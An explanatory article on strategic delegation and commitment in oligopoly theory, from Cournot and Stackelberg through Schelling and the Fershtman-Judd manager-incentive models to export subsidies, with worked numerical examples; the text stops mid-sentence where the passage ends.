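# Strategic distortion in oligopoly: how firms with market power gain by committing to biased positions

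## Oligopoly, commitment and the value of moving first

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's decisions affect what the others earn. Since the 1980s, a branch of game theory has held that in such a market, an owner who cares only about profit may earn more by telling the firm's manager to pursue sales as well. For example, Fershtman and Judd (1987) found in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* that when rival firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner will reward the manager for extra output more generously than the extra profit warrants. This differs from the usual assumption in economics that an owner who wants profit will tell the manager to maximise it.

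The instruction changes how the manager will behave, and rivals who know about it adjust their own plans in a way that benefits the owner. A strategic distortion is a deliberate departure of this kind from one's true objective or best estimate of the facts. The counterparty is the party whose decision the distortion aims to change, most often a rival but sometimes a customer, an entrant, a supplier or a government. A biased position is the distorted goal, belief, contract or trading position, which differs from what would maximise the holder's profit if nobody reacted to it. An owner who hands a decision to an agent with a different objective, in order to influence others, engages in strategic delegation.

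The idea draws on much older theory about how a few sellers compete, and on an observation about bargaining that the American economist Thomas Schelling made in the 1950s.

### Two firms that choose quantities

Cournot (1838), in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*, imagined two proprietors who own identical springs and sell to the same market. The more they sell in total, the lower the price. Neither controls how much the other sells, so each can only choose the quantity that is best for him given the other's quantity. Economists now call this choice his best response.

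Suppose that the price equals 100 minus the total output of two firms, and that each unit costs 40 to make. Both firms have market power, which is the ability to move the price by one's own decisions: an extra unit from either of them lowers the price by 1 for both. If firm 1 makes q₁ units and firm 2 makes q₂, firm 1 earns

(100 − q₁ − q₂ − 40) × q₁ = (60 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁.

For a given q₂, firm 1's profit is greatest where 60 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0, so its best response is q₁ = 30 − q₂/2. Firm 2 faces the same problem, so its best response is q₂ = 30 − q₁/2. Both equations hold only when each firm produces 20 units. The price is then 60 and each firm earns 20 × 20 = 400.

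This pair is a Nash equilibrium. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) defines this as a prediction of each player's strategy in which every strategy maximises that player's own expected payoff, given the predictions about everyone else. The players could not all believe any other prediction, because at least one of them would want to depart from it.

Both firms could earn more by cooperating. If they made 15 units each, the price would be 70 and each would earn 450. But if one firm keeps to 15, the other's best response is 22.5 units, which earns it about 506. Cournot saw this problem and concluded that producers could hold the joint optimum only by "a formal engagement", which would be a promise between the two sellers. In the rest of the theory, a firm commits on its own, without the rival's consent and often at the rival's expense.

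Cournot's sellers choose quantities. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand objected to this in an 1883 review, which economists treat as the origin of the rival model, where firms choose prices, as Magnan de Bornier recounts in *The "Cournot-Bertrand Debate"*. In the textbook version, buyers go to whichever seller is cheaper. If both firms charged 60, either could charge 59.99 and take the whole market. Each firm gains by undercutting the other at any price above cost, so the price falls to the unit cost of 40 and neither makes a profit. For a straight demand line that starts at a price of a, and a unit cost of b, Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, give a price of (a + 2b)/3 under quantity competition and b under price competition. With a = 100 and b = 40, these prices are 60 and 40. They thought it "witless to argue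 in the abstract" about which model was correct, since the answer depends on the details of the market.

For strategic distortion, how a rival reacts matters more than whether firms choose quantities or prices. In the example, when firm 1 makes one more unit, firm 2's gain from its own last unit drops by 1, so firm 2 makes less. Such choices are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one player chooses more, the other chooses less. With strategic complements, the other also chooses more, as when one shop raises its prices and a competing shop then finds it profitable to raise its own. In *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1983), Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer distinguished the two by whether more aggressive play by one firm lowers or raises its competitors' marginal profit. They also warned against equating this distinction with the one between quantities and prices. Quantities are usually substitutes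 and prices usually complements, but quantities become complements when, for instance, demand has constant elasticity (a 1 per cent price rise always loses the same percentage of sales).

### Moving first

Cournot's firms decide at the same time. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described in 1934 what happens if one of them goes first. Let firm 1 produce its output, and let firm 2 see the stock before deciding on its own. Firm 2 still chooses its best response, 30 − q₁/2. But firm 1 no longer has to take firm 2's output as fixed, because it can work out what each of its own choices will lead to. Putting firm 2's response into firm 1's profit gives

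(60 − q₁ − 30 + q₁/2) × q₁ = (30 − q₁/2) × q₁,

which is greatest at q₁ = 30. Firm 2 then makes 15 units, the price is 55, and the profits are 450 for firm 1 and 225 for firm 2.

Firm 1's extra 50 comes from firm 2 cutting its output in response to firm 1's increase, and most of the theory that follows is a variation on this effect. Suppose firm 1 makes d units more than its Cournot output of 20. If firm 2 stayed at 20, firm 1 would earn (20 − d)(20 + d) = 400 − d², so any increase would lower its profit. If firm 2 sees the increase and responds, it cuts its own output by d/2, and firm 1 earns (20 − d/2)(20 + d) = 400 + 10d − d²/2.

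| Firm 1's output | Firm 1's profit if firm 2 stays at 20 | Firm 2's output if it responds | Firm 1's profit if firm 2 responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 20 | 400 |
| 22 | 396 | 19 | 418 |
| 25 | 375 | 17.5 | 437.5 |
| 30 | 300 | 15 | 450 |
| 35 | 175 | 12.5 | 437.5 |

The first two extra units would reduce firm 1's profit by only 4 if firm 2 did not react, because small errors matter little near the top of a profit curve. But firm 2 cuts its output by one unit, which raises the price by 1 on all 22 units that firm 1 sells and adds 22 to firm 1's profit. A small distortion therefore raises profit whenever the rival reacts in the helpful direction. A large distortion may not, because the direct loss grows with the square of the distortion. Once firm 1 produces more than 30 units, it loses some of what it gained.

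Once firm 2 has settled on 15 units, firm 1's best response would be to make 22.5 units instead of 30, earning about 506 instead of 450. Firm 1 gets its 450 only because it cannot take the output back. This makes going first a commitment, a step taken in advance that fixes or reshapes one's own later behaviour.

Games with stages also need a stricter notion of equilibrium, because Nash's definition allows empty threats. Suppose firm 2 announces that it will make 20 units if firm 1 makes 20, and 30 units otherwise. If firm 1 believes this, it does best to make 20 and earn 400, since any other output earns it at most 225. Firm 2 cannot do better either, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. But if firm 1 made 30 anyway, firm 2 would have to make 30 to carry out its threat, driving the price down to 40 and earning nothing, when it could have made 15 and earned 225. Subgame-perfect equilibrium,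 introduced by the German economist Reinhard Selten, rules out such threats. It requires each player's plan to be a best response from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach. In a two-stage game, one finds it by solving the last stage first, as in the calculation above. Here the only outcome it leaves is the one where firm 1 makes 30 units and firm 2 makes 15.

Kreps and Scheinkman used the same method on a game that combines Cournot's model with Bertrand's. Two firms first build capacity, then see each other's capacity, and then compete on price. Without capacity limits, price competition would push the price down to cost. Yet under fairly mild assumptions about demand, the only equilibrium outcome is Cournot's, which in the running example means 20 units each at a price of 60. A firm with capacity for 20 units has little to gain by undercutting, since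 it could not serve the customers it won. The result shows how much an earlier, visible step can change later competition, though Kreps and Scheinkman did not present the game as a description of a real industry, and they noted that the result depends on an assumption about which customers are served first when the cheaper firm runs out.

### Binding oneself, and hiring someone to do it

Stackelberg's leader has an advantage because it happens to move first. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) asked how people without that advantage can create it for themselves, and answered that they can give up some of their own freedom. He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding treatise of game theory rather than the treatise itself.

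Schelling's main example is the sale of a house. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for it, the seller knows this, and the buyer would like to pay $16,000. Simply claiming that he will go no higher is not very convincing. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer has made every higher price worse for himself and no outcome better, yet he comes out $4,000 ahead of a buyer who pays the full $20,000. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) treated it as a general principle that a player may gain when some or even all of his possible outcomes get worse and none improves.

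Bets like this are hard to arrange, and Schelling admitted that the example was artificial. Using a delegate is a more ordinary way to set the same limit. A board of directors can authorise an agent to pay at most $16,000 and then not meet again for months. The principal can also bring in somebody with different incentives. A private motorist who threatens to sue over a car accident may well back down, but an insurance company's threat is more credible because the company has a reputation to maintain for future accidents. Schelling's harsher example is the extortionist who uses sadists to collect, because victims expect them to carry out threats that a calmer employer might not.

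The 1960 book also gives a small numerical example. The counterparty first picks left or right, and then the owner picks top or bottom. An agent is available, and he receives his own payoff from each outcome.

| | Counterparty picks left | Counterparty picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Owner 5, counterparty 3, agent 2 | Owner 0, counterparty 2, agent 1 |
| Bottom | Owner 0, counterparty 4, agent 1 | Owner 1, counterparty 5, agent 0 |

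If the owner keeps the decision, he will choose top if the counterparty picks left and bottom if the counterparty picks right. The counterparty would get 3 from left and 5 from right, so it picks right and the owner gets 1. If the owner instead hands the decision irrevocably to the agent, who prefers top in either case, the counterparty would get 3 from left and 2 from right. It picks left, and the owner gets 5. Even if the owner has to pay the agent's 2 himself, he keeps 3.

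The agent is useful because of a threat he never has to carry out. If the counterparty had picked right, the agent would have picked top, leaving his employer with 0 instead of 1. The counterparty knows that an owner acting for himself would not do that. The sales-minded manager in later oligopoly models plays much the same role, except that he does carry out the distorted instruction, and the firm bears some of the cost.

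### Commitments, bluffs and mistakes

A player who makes a commitment arranges for his statement about what he will do to be true, whereas a bluff is false and works only while the other side believes it. Suppose firm 1 cannot produce first and merely announces that it will make 30 units. If firm 2 believed this and made 15, firm 1 would do best to break its word and make 22.5. Firm 2 can work that out too, so it ignores the announcement and both firms make 20. In a game of pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, a player can benefit if the opponent firmly believes something false about his play. Schelling observed that where interests partly overlap, a player who has really bound himself wants the other side to know the truth, and whether the other side can know it becomes a serious practical question.

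An honest mistake differs from both, since it involves no plan to influence anyone. Cournot considered a producer who leaves the equilibrium because he is "misled as to his true interest", and argued that a series of shrinking reactions would bring him back. In the example, firm 1 wrongly makes 30 units and firm 2 answers with 15. Firm 1 then corrects itself to 22.5, firm 2 moves to 18.75, firm 1 to about 20.6, and so on towards 20 each. This assumes that each producer, rather short-sightedly, keeps expecting the other to stand still. Stackelberg's leader also starts with 30 units, but he keeps his advantage because he cannot cut his output afterwards.

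The firm's motive therefore matters less than whether its rivals expect the distortion to last. A firm that stubbornly overrates its prospects may hold its rivals back and profit by accident, provided that they expect the error to persist. A planned distortion that the firm can quietly drop is worth no more than a bluff. Because the tactic can work by accident, it is also difficult to identify in practice. Schelling conceded that an observer can seldom say with confidence whether somebody used it by calculation, by intuition or inadvertently.

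### Why the firm has to be large

In the quantity example, firm 1 affects firm 2 only through the price. Firm 1's extra output lowers the price firm 2 can expect, so firm 2's last units are no longer worth making and it cuts back. A firm without market power cannot cause this response. Cournot described the limiting case, in which each producer's output is so small that removing it would not noticeably change the price. Such a producer expands until the cost of the last unit equals the market price, and has no reason to consider how others will react.

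If the example also included a tiny third producer that could bring at most 0.02 units to market, its output would change the price by no more than 0.02 before the others reacted, and would shift either large firm's best response by no more than 0.01 units. If this producer committed to producing at a loss, it would bear the loss and gain almost nothing in return.

Size here is relative to the counterparty, though. The man who bet on the house has no influence over the housing market, but he is large relative to this seller because he is the seller's only buyer. If a wheat farmer made a similar bet about the price of wheat, grain merchants would buy from someone else.

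## How a sales-minded manager makes a rival cut output

Most firms cannot go first as Stackelberg's leader does, because they choose output at about the same time as their rivals. In the mid-1980s, economists showed that an owner can still gain the leader's advantage by changing what she rewards her manager for. She must do this before the rival chooses its output, but she commits to the manager's incentives rather than to a quantity.

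Three models established the result. Fershtman and Judd circulated theirs as a discussion paper in 1984 and published it in 1987. John Vickers published his in 1985, and showed that hiring a manager with a taste for sales is a dominant strategy, meaning that it raises the owner's profit whatever the rival's owner does. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, asked whether firms with separate owners and managers maximise profits, and found that under quantity competition they behave more like perfectly competitive firms than Cournot's producers do. Fershtman and Judd examined the effects of uncertain costs in the most depth. They and Sklivas also studied price competition, where owners gain by discouraging their managers from pursuing sales.

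### The instruction and the perceived cost

In Fershtman and Judd's version, the manager maximises

a × profit + (1 − a) × sales revenue,

and the owner chooses the weight a. If a is 1, the manager simply maximises profit. If a is below 1, he also values sales for their own sake. Because profit is revenue minus cost, the expression is equal to

revenue − a × cost.

The manager therefore behaves exactly like a profit-maximiser whose unit cost is a times the true cost. This lower figure is his perceived cost. In the running example, where a unit costs 40 to make, a weight of 0.7 gives a perceived cost of 28. The manager knows the true cost, but only 28 of the 40 counts against his bonus.

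Fanti, Gori and Sodini point out in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game* that Vickers used a slightly different contract. His manager maximises profit plus a flat bonus for each unit sold, whereas Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas, tied the reward to revenue. Lambertini and Trombetta (1998) show in *Delegation and Firms' Ability to Collude* that the two contracts lead to the same behaviour if the flat bonus equals (1 − a) times the unit cost, which is 12 per unit here.

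The biased instruction need not raise the manager's pay. In Lambertini and Trombetta's account, his pay has a fixed part and a part that rises with his performance on the objective he is given, and the owner sets the fixed part so that the total equals the wage the manager requires. The level of pay then has no effect on output, which depends only on how the manager trades profit against sales.

In the first stage of the game, both owners simultaneously choose their weights. In the second, both managers, who know both weights, simultaneously choose their outputs. It is essential that each manager knows his rival's contract, because a secret contract could not change what the rival does.

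### Solving the game backwards

The last stage comes first. Call the two perceived costs k₁ and k₂. Manager 1 maximises (100 − q₁ − q₂ − k₁) × q₁, so his best response is q₁ = (100 − k₁ − q₂)/2, and manager 2 has the matching rule. Both rules hold only when

q₁ = (100 − 2k₁ + k₂)/3 and q₂ = (100 − 2k₂ + k₁)/3.

If both perceived costs are 40, each firm makes the Cournot output of 20 units. Each time owner 1 lowers k₁ by 3, her manager makes 2 more units, the rival's manager makes 1 fewer, and the price falls by 1. With k₁ at 37, firm 1 makes 22 units and earns 418, the same as if firm 2 had seen it produce those units before choosing its own output.

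Now for the owners, who care about the true cost of 40. The price is (100 + k₁ + k₂)/3, so firm 1's true profit is

(k₁ + k₂ − 20)/3 × (100 − 2k₁ + k₂)/3.

For a given k₂, this is greatest where k₁ = 35 − k₂/4.

Suppose only owner 1 distorts, so k₂ stays at 40. Her best choice of k₁ is then 25, a weight of 0.625. Her manager makes 30 units, the rival makes 15, the price is 55, and the profits are 450 and 225. These are the same as in the Stackelberg model, even though both managers choose at the same time. The outcomes match because, as Huck, Müller and Normann (2000) explain in *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, an owner who can freely shape her manager's responses can select any combination of outputs on the rival's best-response line, and a Stackelberg leader chooses from the same line.

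The contract also removes the leader's incentive to cut output once firm 2 has settled on 15 units. With a perceived cost of 25, the manager's best response to 15 units is (100 − 25 − 15)/2 = 30.

Owner 2 can reason in the same way. If owner 1 follows the rule k₁ = 35 − k₂/4 and owner 2 follows its mirror image, the only solution is a perceived cost of 28 for each, or a weight of 0.7. Both managers make 24 units, the price is 52, and each firm earns 12 × 24 = 288. Each owner distorts somewhat less than she would against an unbiased rival, since a rival's aggressive production makes extra output less valuable. But neither goes back to the true cost, because the rule gives a perceived cost below 35 for any positive k₂.

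In terms of Sklivas's comparison, the price falls from 60 under Cournot competition to 52, compared with 40 under perfect competition. Buyers gain from the lower price, and the owners lose.

The result depends on the managers choosing simultaneously. In *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011), the owners first set public incentives, and then the managers commit to quantities one after another. The owner whose manager moves first gives him no sales incentive, because he takes the rival's reaction into account anyway. The owner of the later firm does give a sales incentive. With two firms and the numbers of the running example, the paper's formulas give the later manager a perceived cost of 20. The earlier manager expects an aggressive competitor, so he makes only 20 units, and the later one makes 30. At a price of 50, the first mover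 earns a profit of 200 and the other firm earns 300. A public incentive can therefore reverse the first mover's advantage in Stackelberg's model, because the owner commits to it before either manager chooses a quantity.

### Why both owners distort and both regret it

In a simple version of the owners' problem, each chooses a perceived cost of either 40 (plain profit) or 28 (the biased instruction). If only firm 1 distorts, it makes 28 units and firm 2 makes 16, at a price of 56. The table gives firm 1's profit first.

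| | Owner 2 chooses 40 | Owner 2 chooses 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 chooses 40 | 400 / 400 | 256 / 448 |
| Owner 1 chooses 28 | 448 / 256 | 288 / 288 |

If owner 2 asks for plain profit, owner 1 earns 448 by distorting and 400 otherwise. If owner 2 distorts, owner 1 earns 288 by distorting and 256 otherwise. Distorting is better in both cases, and owner 2 faces the same figures. Both therefore distort and earn 288 each, though they would earn 400 each if both asked for plain profit. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a dominant strategy but both would be better off if neither used it. Huck and colleagues built their laboratory experiment on this game, with slightly rounded payoffs.

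In this equilibrium, each owner earns more by distorting her manager's incentives than she would if she alone stopped, but less than she would if no owner did it.

Owners who meet repeatedly may be able to avoid mutual distortion. Lambertini and Trombetta considered an understanding not to distort, backed by the threat that if one owner breaks it, both will distort forever. An owner who breaks it with the most profitable one-sided distortion gains 50 once (450 instead of 400), then loses 112 in every later period (288 instead of 400). The understanding holds if a unit of profit next period is worth at least 25/81, or about 0.31, of a unit today. This condition is not demanding unless the periods are very long or one of the firms may soon leave the market.

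Owners could also use the contracts to run a cartel. If both set a perceived cost of 55, well above the true cost, their managers make 15 units each and the firms reach the joint optimum of 450 each. But this arrangement is fragile, because an owner could cheat by secretly setting her perceived cost at 21.25 when the contracts came up for renewal. The other manager, still instructed to hold back, would cut his output to less than 4 units. The cheat would earn about 703 and her partner about 70, whereas cheating in an ordinary cartel over quantities earns only about 506. So Lambertini and Trombetta found that owners need more patience to collude through contracts than to collude on output directly. They must value next period's profit at no less than 0.61 of today's, against 0.53 for colluding on output. If the managers are patient enough to collude on output by themselves, the owners do best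 to ask them simply to maximize profit, and then collect the cartel's earnings.

The dilemma also assumes that each owner dictates the contract. Fanti and colleagues let managers bargain over it and found that asking for plain profit can then become the equilibrium, depending on the managers' bargaining power and how similar the products are. The running example suggests why. A manager who enjoys sales will press for a lower perceived cost than the owner wants. Against an unbiased rival, the owner gains from any perceived cost between 10 and 40, but below 10 she earns less than the 400 she would earn without offering a sales bonus. Against a rival with a perceived cost of 28, the lower limit is 16.

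### When one firm has lower costs

So far, the two firms have been identical. Now suppose firm 1's unit cost stays at 40 but firm 2's is higher. Solving the same two stages gives the following results.

| Firm 2's true cost | Perceived costs the owners choose | Firm 1's market share without distortion | Firm 1's market share with distortion | Profits without distortion | Profits with distortion |
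|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 and 28 | 50% | 50% | 400 / 400 | 288 / 288 |
| 50 | 24 and 44 | 64% | 73% | 544 / 178 | 512 / 72 |
| 55 | 22 and 52 | 71% | 86% | 625 / 100 | 648 / 18 |

The owner of the low-cost firm distorts more, as Fershtman and Judd also found. She earns a larger margin on each unit, so each sale the rival gives up is worth more to her. The owner of the high-cost firm still distorts, but by only 3 when her true cost is 55. Delegation therefore widens the gap in market share caused by the cost difference.

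In the last row, the prisoner's dilemma has disappeared. Firm 1 earns 648 when both owners distort and 625 when neither does, so it would not agree that both should stop. *A note on managerial delegation with asymmetric and convex costs* (2015) reports the same pattern when each further unit costs more to make than the one before. Both owners still choose to delegate, and the more efficient firm gains if the cost gap is wide enough. In the note's illustration, where demand starts at a price of 1 and the rival's costs start at 0.66 per unit, the efficient firm gains only if its own costs start below about 0.10. The constant-cost example needs a large gap too, since firm 2's cost has to exceed about 53, and at 60 firm 2 would stop producing. For firms with roughly similar costs, the prisoner's dilemma remains the better description.

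### When owners do not know the costs

Owners usually write contracts before they know exactly what production will cost. Fershtman and Judd found that this uncertainty leads owners to distort their managers' incentives less, but that they distort them more when the two firms' costs tend to move together.

In a variant of the example, each firm's unit cost is either 30 or 50 with equal probability, so the average is still 40. The owners choose their weights before the costs are known, and both managers learn both costs before they produce. The equilibrium weight rises from 0.7 to about 0.74 if the two costs are independent, and to about 0.73 if they are always the same. Both weights are closer to plain profit maximisation.

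The reason is that a single percentage doesn't suit every combination of costs. If the costs were known in advance, an owner with a cost of 30 and a rival at 50 would want to take 22 off her manager's perceived cost. If her cost were 50 and her rival's 30, she would take off only 2. But a weight of 0.7 takes 9 off a cost of 30 and 15 off a cost of 50. Because this gives the manager the largest push when extra sales are worth least, the owner chooses a milder distortion. When the costs move together, the ideal reductions are 14 if both are low and 10 if both are high. The percentage still takes more off the high cost when it should take less, but it is closer to the ideal.

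This also means the two founding contracts are interchangeable only when the cost is known. A flat bonus per unit, as in Vickers's model, does not grow with the cost. If both owners in this example used one, they would set it at 12 whether or not costs were uncertain, and however closely they were related. The weakening that Fershtman and Judd found therefore seems to come at least partly from tying the reward to revenue, and it may not occur with every sales incentive.

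### Why not simply order a fixed output?

An owner who wants her rival to expect high output could order her manager to make a certain number of units and forbid him to change it. Having the manager maximize a weighted average of profit and revenue seems roundabout by comparison.

When costs are known, this is a serious objection. Suppose manager 2 has a perceived cost of 28. Owner 1 can earn at most 288 with a revenue contract, and she can earn the same amount by ordering 24 units. But once firm 1's output is fixed, nothing owner 2 tells her manager can make firm 1 produce less, so she has no reason to distort. She would do better to ask for plain profit, which leads to 18 units and earns her 324. If both owners order fixed outputs at the same time, they are playing Cournot's game, and each produces 20 units and earns 400.

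If owners may use either kind of contract, the model has three sorts of equilibrium. Both owners may order 20 units, both may use a revenue contract and make 24, or one may order 30 while the other tells its manager to maximise profit and makes 15. The model gives no grounds for choosing among them. The famous result that both owners distort would then be only one of several possibilities, and it would be prominent because the modellers considered only linear contracts.

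When costs are uncertain, an owner can do better with an incentive contract than with a fixed order, because the manager can respond once he learns whether the cost is high or low. Suppose again that each firm's cost is independently 30 or 50, and that the rival's owner uses the equilibrium weight of about 0.74. Owner 1 then earns an average of 307 with the best fixed order and 349 with the best revenue contract.

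The two other equilibria also disappear. If the rival has ordered 20 units, an owner can tell her manager to maximise profit, and he will produce 25 units when the cost is low and 15 when it is high. She then earns 425 on average, compared with 400 from a fixed order of 20. Against a profit-maximising rival, an owner earns 450 by ordering 30 units and about 495 by using a revenue contract. Only the equilibrium in which both owners use biased incentives remains, and in this example any amount of independent uncertainty is enough to rule out the others.

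I find this reply convincing as a defence of flexible instructions, but it does less for the particular contract that Fershtman and Judd chose.

In the same situation, a flat bonus per unit would earn owner 1 about 357, more than the revenue contract does. The reply also assumes that an owner cannot write a list of orders in advance, one for each combination of costs. If she could, the list would adapt as well as any manager, and the objection would apply again. The obstacle has to be the difficulty of foreseeing and describing every circumstance, because a contract that pays partly on profit already requires accounts that reveal the costs at the end of the year, so not knowing them cannot be the whole obstacle. Such difficulty is plausible for a large firm with many products, but much less so for a plant that makes a single standard good.

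## Why the bias reverses when firms compete on price

The managers so far have chosen quantities, but many firms instead set a price and sell to whoever comes. Fershtman and Judd found that the owners of such firms want the opposite bias, and want their managers to act as if a unit costs more than it does. Each manager then charges more, the rival raises its price in response, and both firms earn higher profits. Sklivas found the same reversal, with firms behaving more collusively than they would under ordinary price competition.

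The two products must differ somewhat for this to work. If they were identical, the rival would undercut a manager who acted on an inflated cost and take every customer. So suppose that each firm keeps some customers even when it is the dearer one, and sells

43 − 2 × own price + rival's price

units, at a true cost of 10 each.

### Solving the price game

Call the perceived costs k₁ and k₂ again. Manager 1 maximises (p₁ − k₁) × (43 − 2p₁ + p₂), so his best response is p₁ = (43 + 2k₁ + p₂)/4. If the rival raises its price by 4, he raises his by 1, which makes the prices strategic complements. Manager 2 follows the matching rule, and both rules hold only when

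p₁ = (215 + 8k₁ + 2k₂)/15 and p₂ = (215 + 8k₂ + 2k₁)/15.

If both managers act on the true cost, each charges 21, sells 22 units and earns 11 × 22 = 242.

Given k₂, owner 1 earns the most at the true cost of 10 by setting k₁ = (632.5 + k₂)/56. The same rule applies to owner 2 with k₁ and k₂ swapped, and both rules hold only when each manager's perceived cost is 11.5. Both managers then charge 22 and sell 21 units. Each firm earns 12 × 21 = 252, which is more than it would earn if neither owner biased her manager, because customers pay higher prices.

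In Fershtman and Judd's contract, this means a weight of 1.15 on profit and −0.15 on sales revenue, so the owner penalises her manager for sales. Scrimitore (2010), in *Managerial Incentives and Stackelberg Equilibria in Oligopoly*, likens this to a tax by owners on their managers' spending. A manager who overestimated demand would also charge more, even without a special contract.

If the two firms formed a cartel, they would charge 26.5 and earn about 272 each, so the biased instructions still give them only about a third of the possible gain. Each owner stops at 11.5 because she counts only the benefit to her own firm.

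### Why the rival gains more

Suppose each owner chooses between the true cost of 10 and a perceived cost of 11.5. The table gives firm 1's profit first.

| | Owner 2 chooses 10 | Owner 2 chooses 11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 chooses 10 | 242 / 242 | 250.9 / 243.1 |
| Owner 1 chooses 11.5 | 243.1 / 250.9 | 252 / 252 |

Each owner gains by distorting, whatever the other does, just as when firms compete on quantity. But when firms compete on price, both owners end up better off than if neither had distorted, so there is no prisoner's dilemma.

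If only owner 1 distorts, however, her rival, firm 2, gets most of the benefit. Owner 1's manager raises his price from 21 to 21.8, which would reduce her firm's profit by 1.28 if firm 2 kept its price at 21. But firm 2 responds by raising its price to 21.2. This adds 0.2 units to firm 1's sales at a margin of 11.8, worth 2.36, so firm 1 gains 1.08 overall. Firm 2 gains 8.8 from selling 0.8 more units at a margin of 11 when firm 1 raises its price, and another 0.08 from adjusting its own price, for a total of 8.88.

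Scrimitore shows that when exactly one firm distorts, prices are the same as if that firm were a price leader, publicly setting its price before its rivals, however many undistorted rivals it has. The followers undercut the leader and earn more than it does. In the example, if only owner 1 distorts, its best instruction is a perceived cost of about 11.47, which leads to the leader's price of about 21.79.

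The small private gain matters if the commitment is expensive. Suppose that writing and publishing a biased contract costs each owner 2. Neither owner would then do so, because the contract adds only 1.08 or 1.12 to her own profit, even though both would be better off by 8 if both adopted one. Each would rather have the other firm pay to soften competition.

The distortion also depends on how similar the products are. Scrimitore finds that it disappears when they are unrelated or perfect substitutes, and is largest between these extremes. The rival has no reason to react if the products are unrelated, and the firm that keeps its price high loses too many customers if they are nearly identical. When firms compete on quantity instead, the incentive to distort keeps growing as the products become more alike.

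### Which way to lean

Both games follow from the same calculation. Since a small distortion costs the firm almost nothing directly, what matters is the effect through the rival:

(effect on the firm of a higher choice by the rival) × (change in the rival's choice when the firm raises its own).

The firm gains by committing to a somewhat higher choice than it would otherwise make if the product is positive, and a lower one if it is negative. With quantities in the running example, the rival's output hurts the firm and falls when the firm expands. Both effects are negative, so their product is positive and the firm commits to more output. With prices, a higher rival price helps the firm, and the rival raises its price when the firm does, so the product is again positive and the firm commits to a higher price. The firm raises its own choice in both cases, but it needs a lower perceived cost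 to raise output and a higher perceived cost to raise its price.

| What the firms choose | A higher choice by the rival | Rival's reaction to a higher choice by the firm | Profitable commitment | Perceived cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities, as strategic substitutes | Hurts | Chooses less | More output | Below true cost |
| Quantities, as strategic complements | Hurts | Chooses more | Less output | Above true cost |
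| Prices of competing products | Helps | Charges more | Higher price | Above true cost |
| Prices of products used together | Hurts | Charges less | Higher price | Above true cost |

Quantities can be strategic complements for one firm and substitutes for the other in the same market. Suppose buyers always spend 1,000 in total, so the price is 1,000 divided by total output. Firm 1's unit cost is 40 and firm 2's is 60. Without distortion, they make 6 and 4 units at a price of 100, and earn 360 and 160. When the large firm expands, the small one cuts back, so owner 1 wants an aggressive manager. If only she distorts, she does best by telling her manager to treat the unit cost as 20, which raises her profit to 375. But when the small firm cuts back, the large one does too, because the price is now more sensitive to its output. If only owner 2 distorts, she therefore does best by telling her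 manager to treat the unit cost as 80. Firm 2 then makes only 2.8 units, firm 1 reduces its output to 5.6, and owner 2's profit rises to about 167. Rewarding managers for sales would therefore help owner 1 but not owner 2, even though both firms compete on quantity.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1984) generalized this reasoning in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*. They sorted investments by whether they make a firm tougher or softer in later competition, and by how its rivals react to toughness. A "top dog" invests heavily to be tough, while a "puppy dog" holds back to avoid seeming threatening. A "fat cat" invests heavily in something that makes it soft, while a firm with a "lean and hungry look" avoids such investments to stay tough.

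The paper's example of a fat cat's investment is advertising. A firm that has already won many customers is reluctant to cut its price to win the rest, because its existing customers would pay less too. Rasmusen (2001) points out that the argument depends on an unstated assumption that later advertising cannot reach the incumbent's captive customers.

In these terms, a bonus for sales is an investment in toughness. The owner of a firm that chooses quantities overinvests in it, which is the top dog strategy. The owner of a price-setting firm goes further than the puppy dog strategy of underinvesting and makes the bonus negative, penalizing sales.

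*Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985) applies its classification to firms that sell in more than one market. What a firm does in one market can change its marginal cost in another, and so change how its competitors behave there. If expanding in the first market lowers the firm's marginal cost in the second, it will compete harder in the second. Its rivals' response then adds to its profit if they retreat and reduces it if they fight back. The owner's instruction in the delegation models affects competition in the same way, but it changes only the manager's perceived cost.

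*A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 1999) identifies a limit of both schemes. Their clear split between substitutes and complements assumes that the commitment does not directly change how the competitor responds. This holds for a manager's pay contract, which does not affect the rival's costs or demand, but not for research that the rival can copy, which lowers the rival's costs too. Such research can make the firm itself tougher and still have the opposite effect overall.

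### Export subsidies and the cost of guessing wrong

Governments can make the same kind of commitment on behalf of their exporters. Suppose two countries each have one firm, and both firms sell only in a third country, so neither government has to consider its own consumers. A subsidy lowers the firm's unit cost but not the country's, because taxpayers fund it. The national gain is therefore the firm's profit calculated at its unsubsidized cost, which is the same objective the owner had in the delegation game.

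Brander and Spencer (1985) found that when firms compete on quantity, each government should subsidise its exporter. In the earlier quantity example, a government acting alone would pay 15 per unit, and the country would earn the Stackelberg leader's profit after subtracting the subsidy. Eaton and Grossman (1986) showed in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* that a tax is generally best if firms compete on price.

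Eaton and Grossman (1986) traced the reversal to a gap between how the foreign firm responds and how the home firm expects it to respond. When firms choose quantities, the home firm takes its rival's output as given. The rival would in fact cut back if the home firm expanded, so the home firm produces less than would be best for the country. When firms choose prices, the home firm charges too little because it doesn't account for its rival following a price increase. If the home firm's expectations are correct, the government has nothing to fix and free trade is best.

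To see how much depends on the mode of competition, take the customers and costs of the price example and let the firms choose quantities instead. The same demand can be written as

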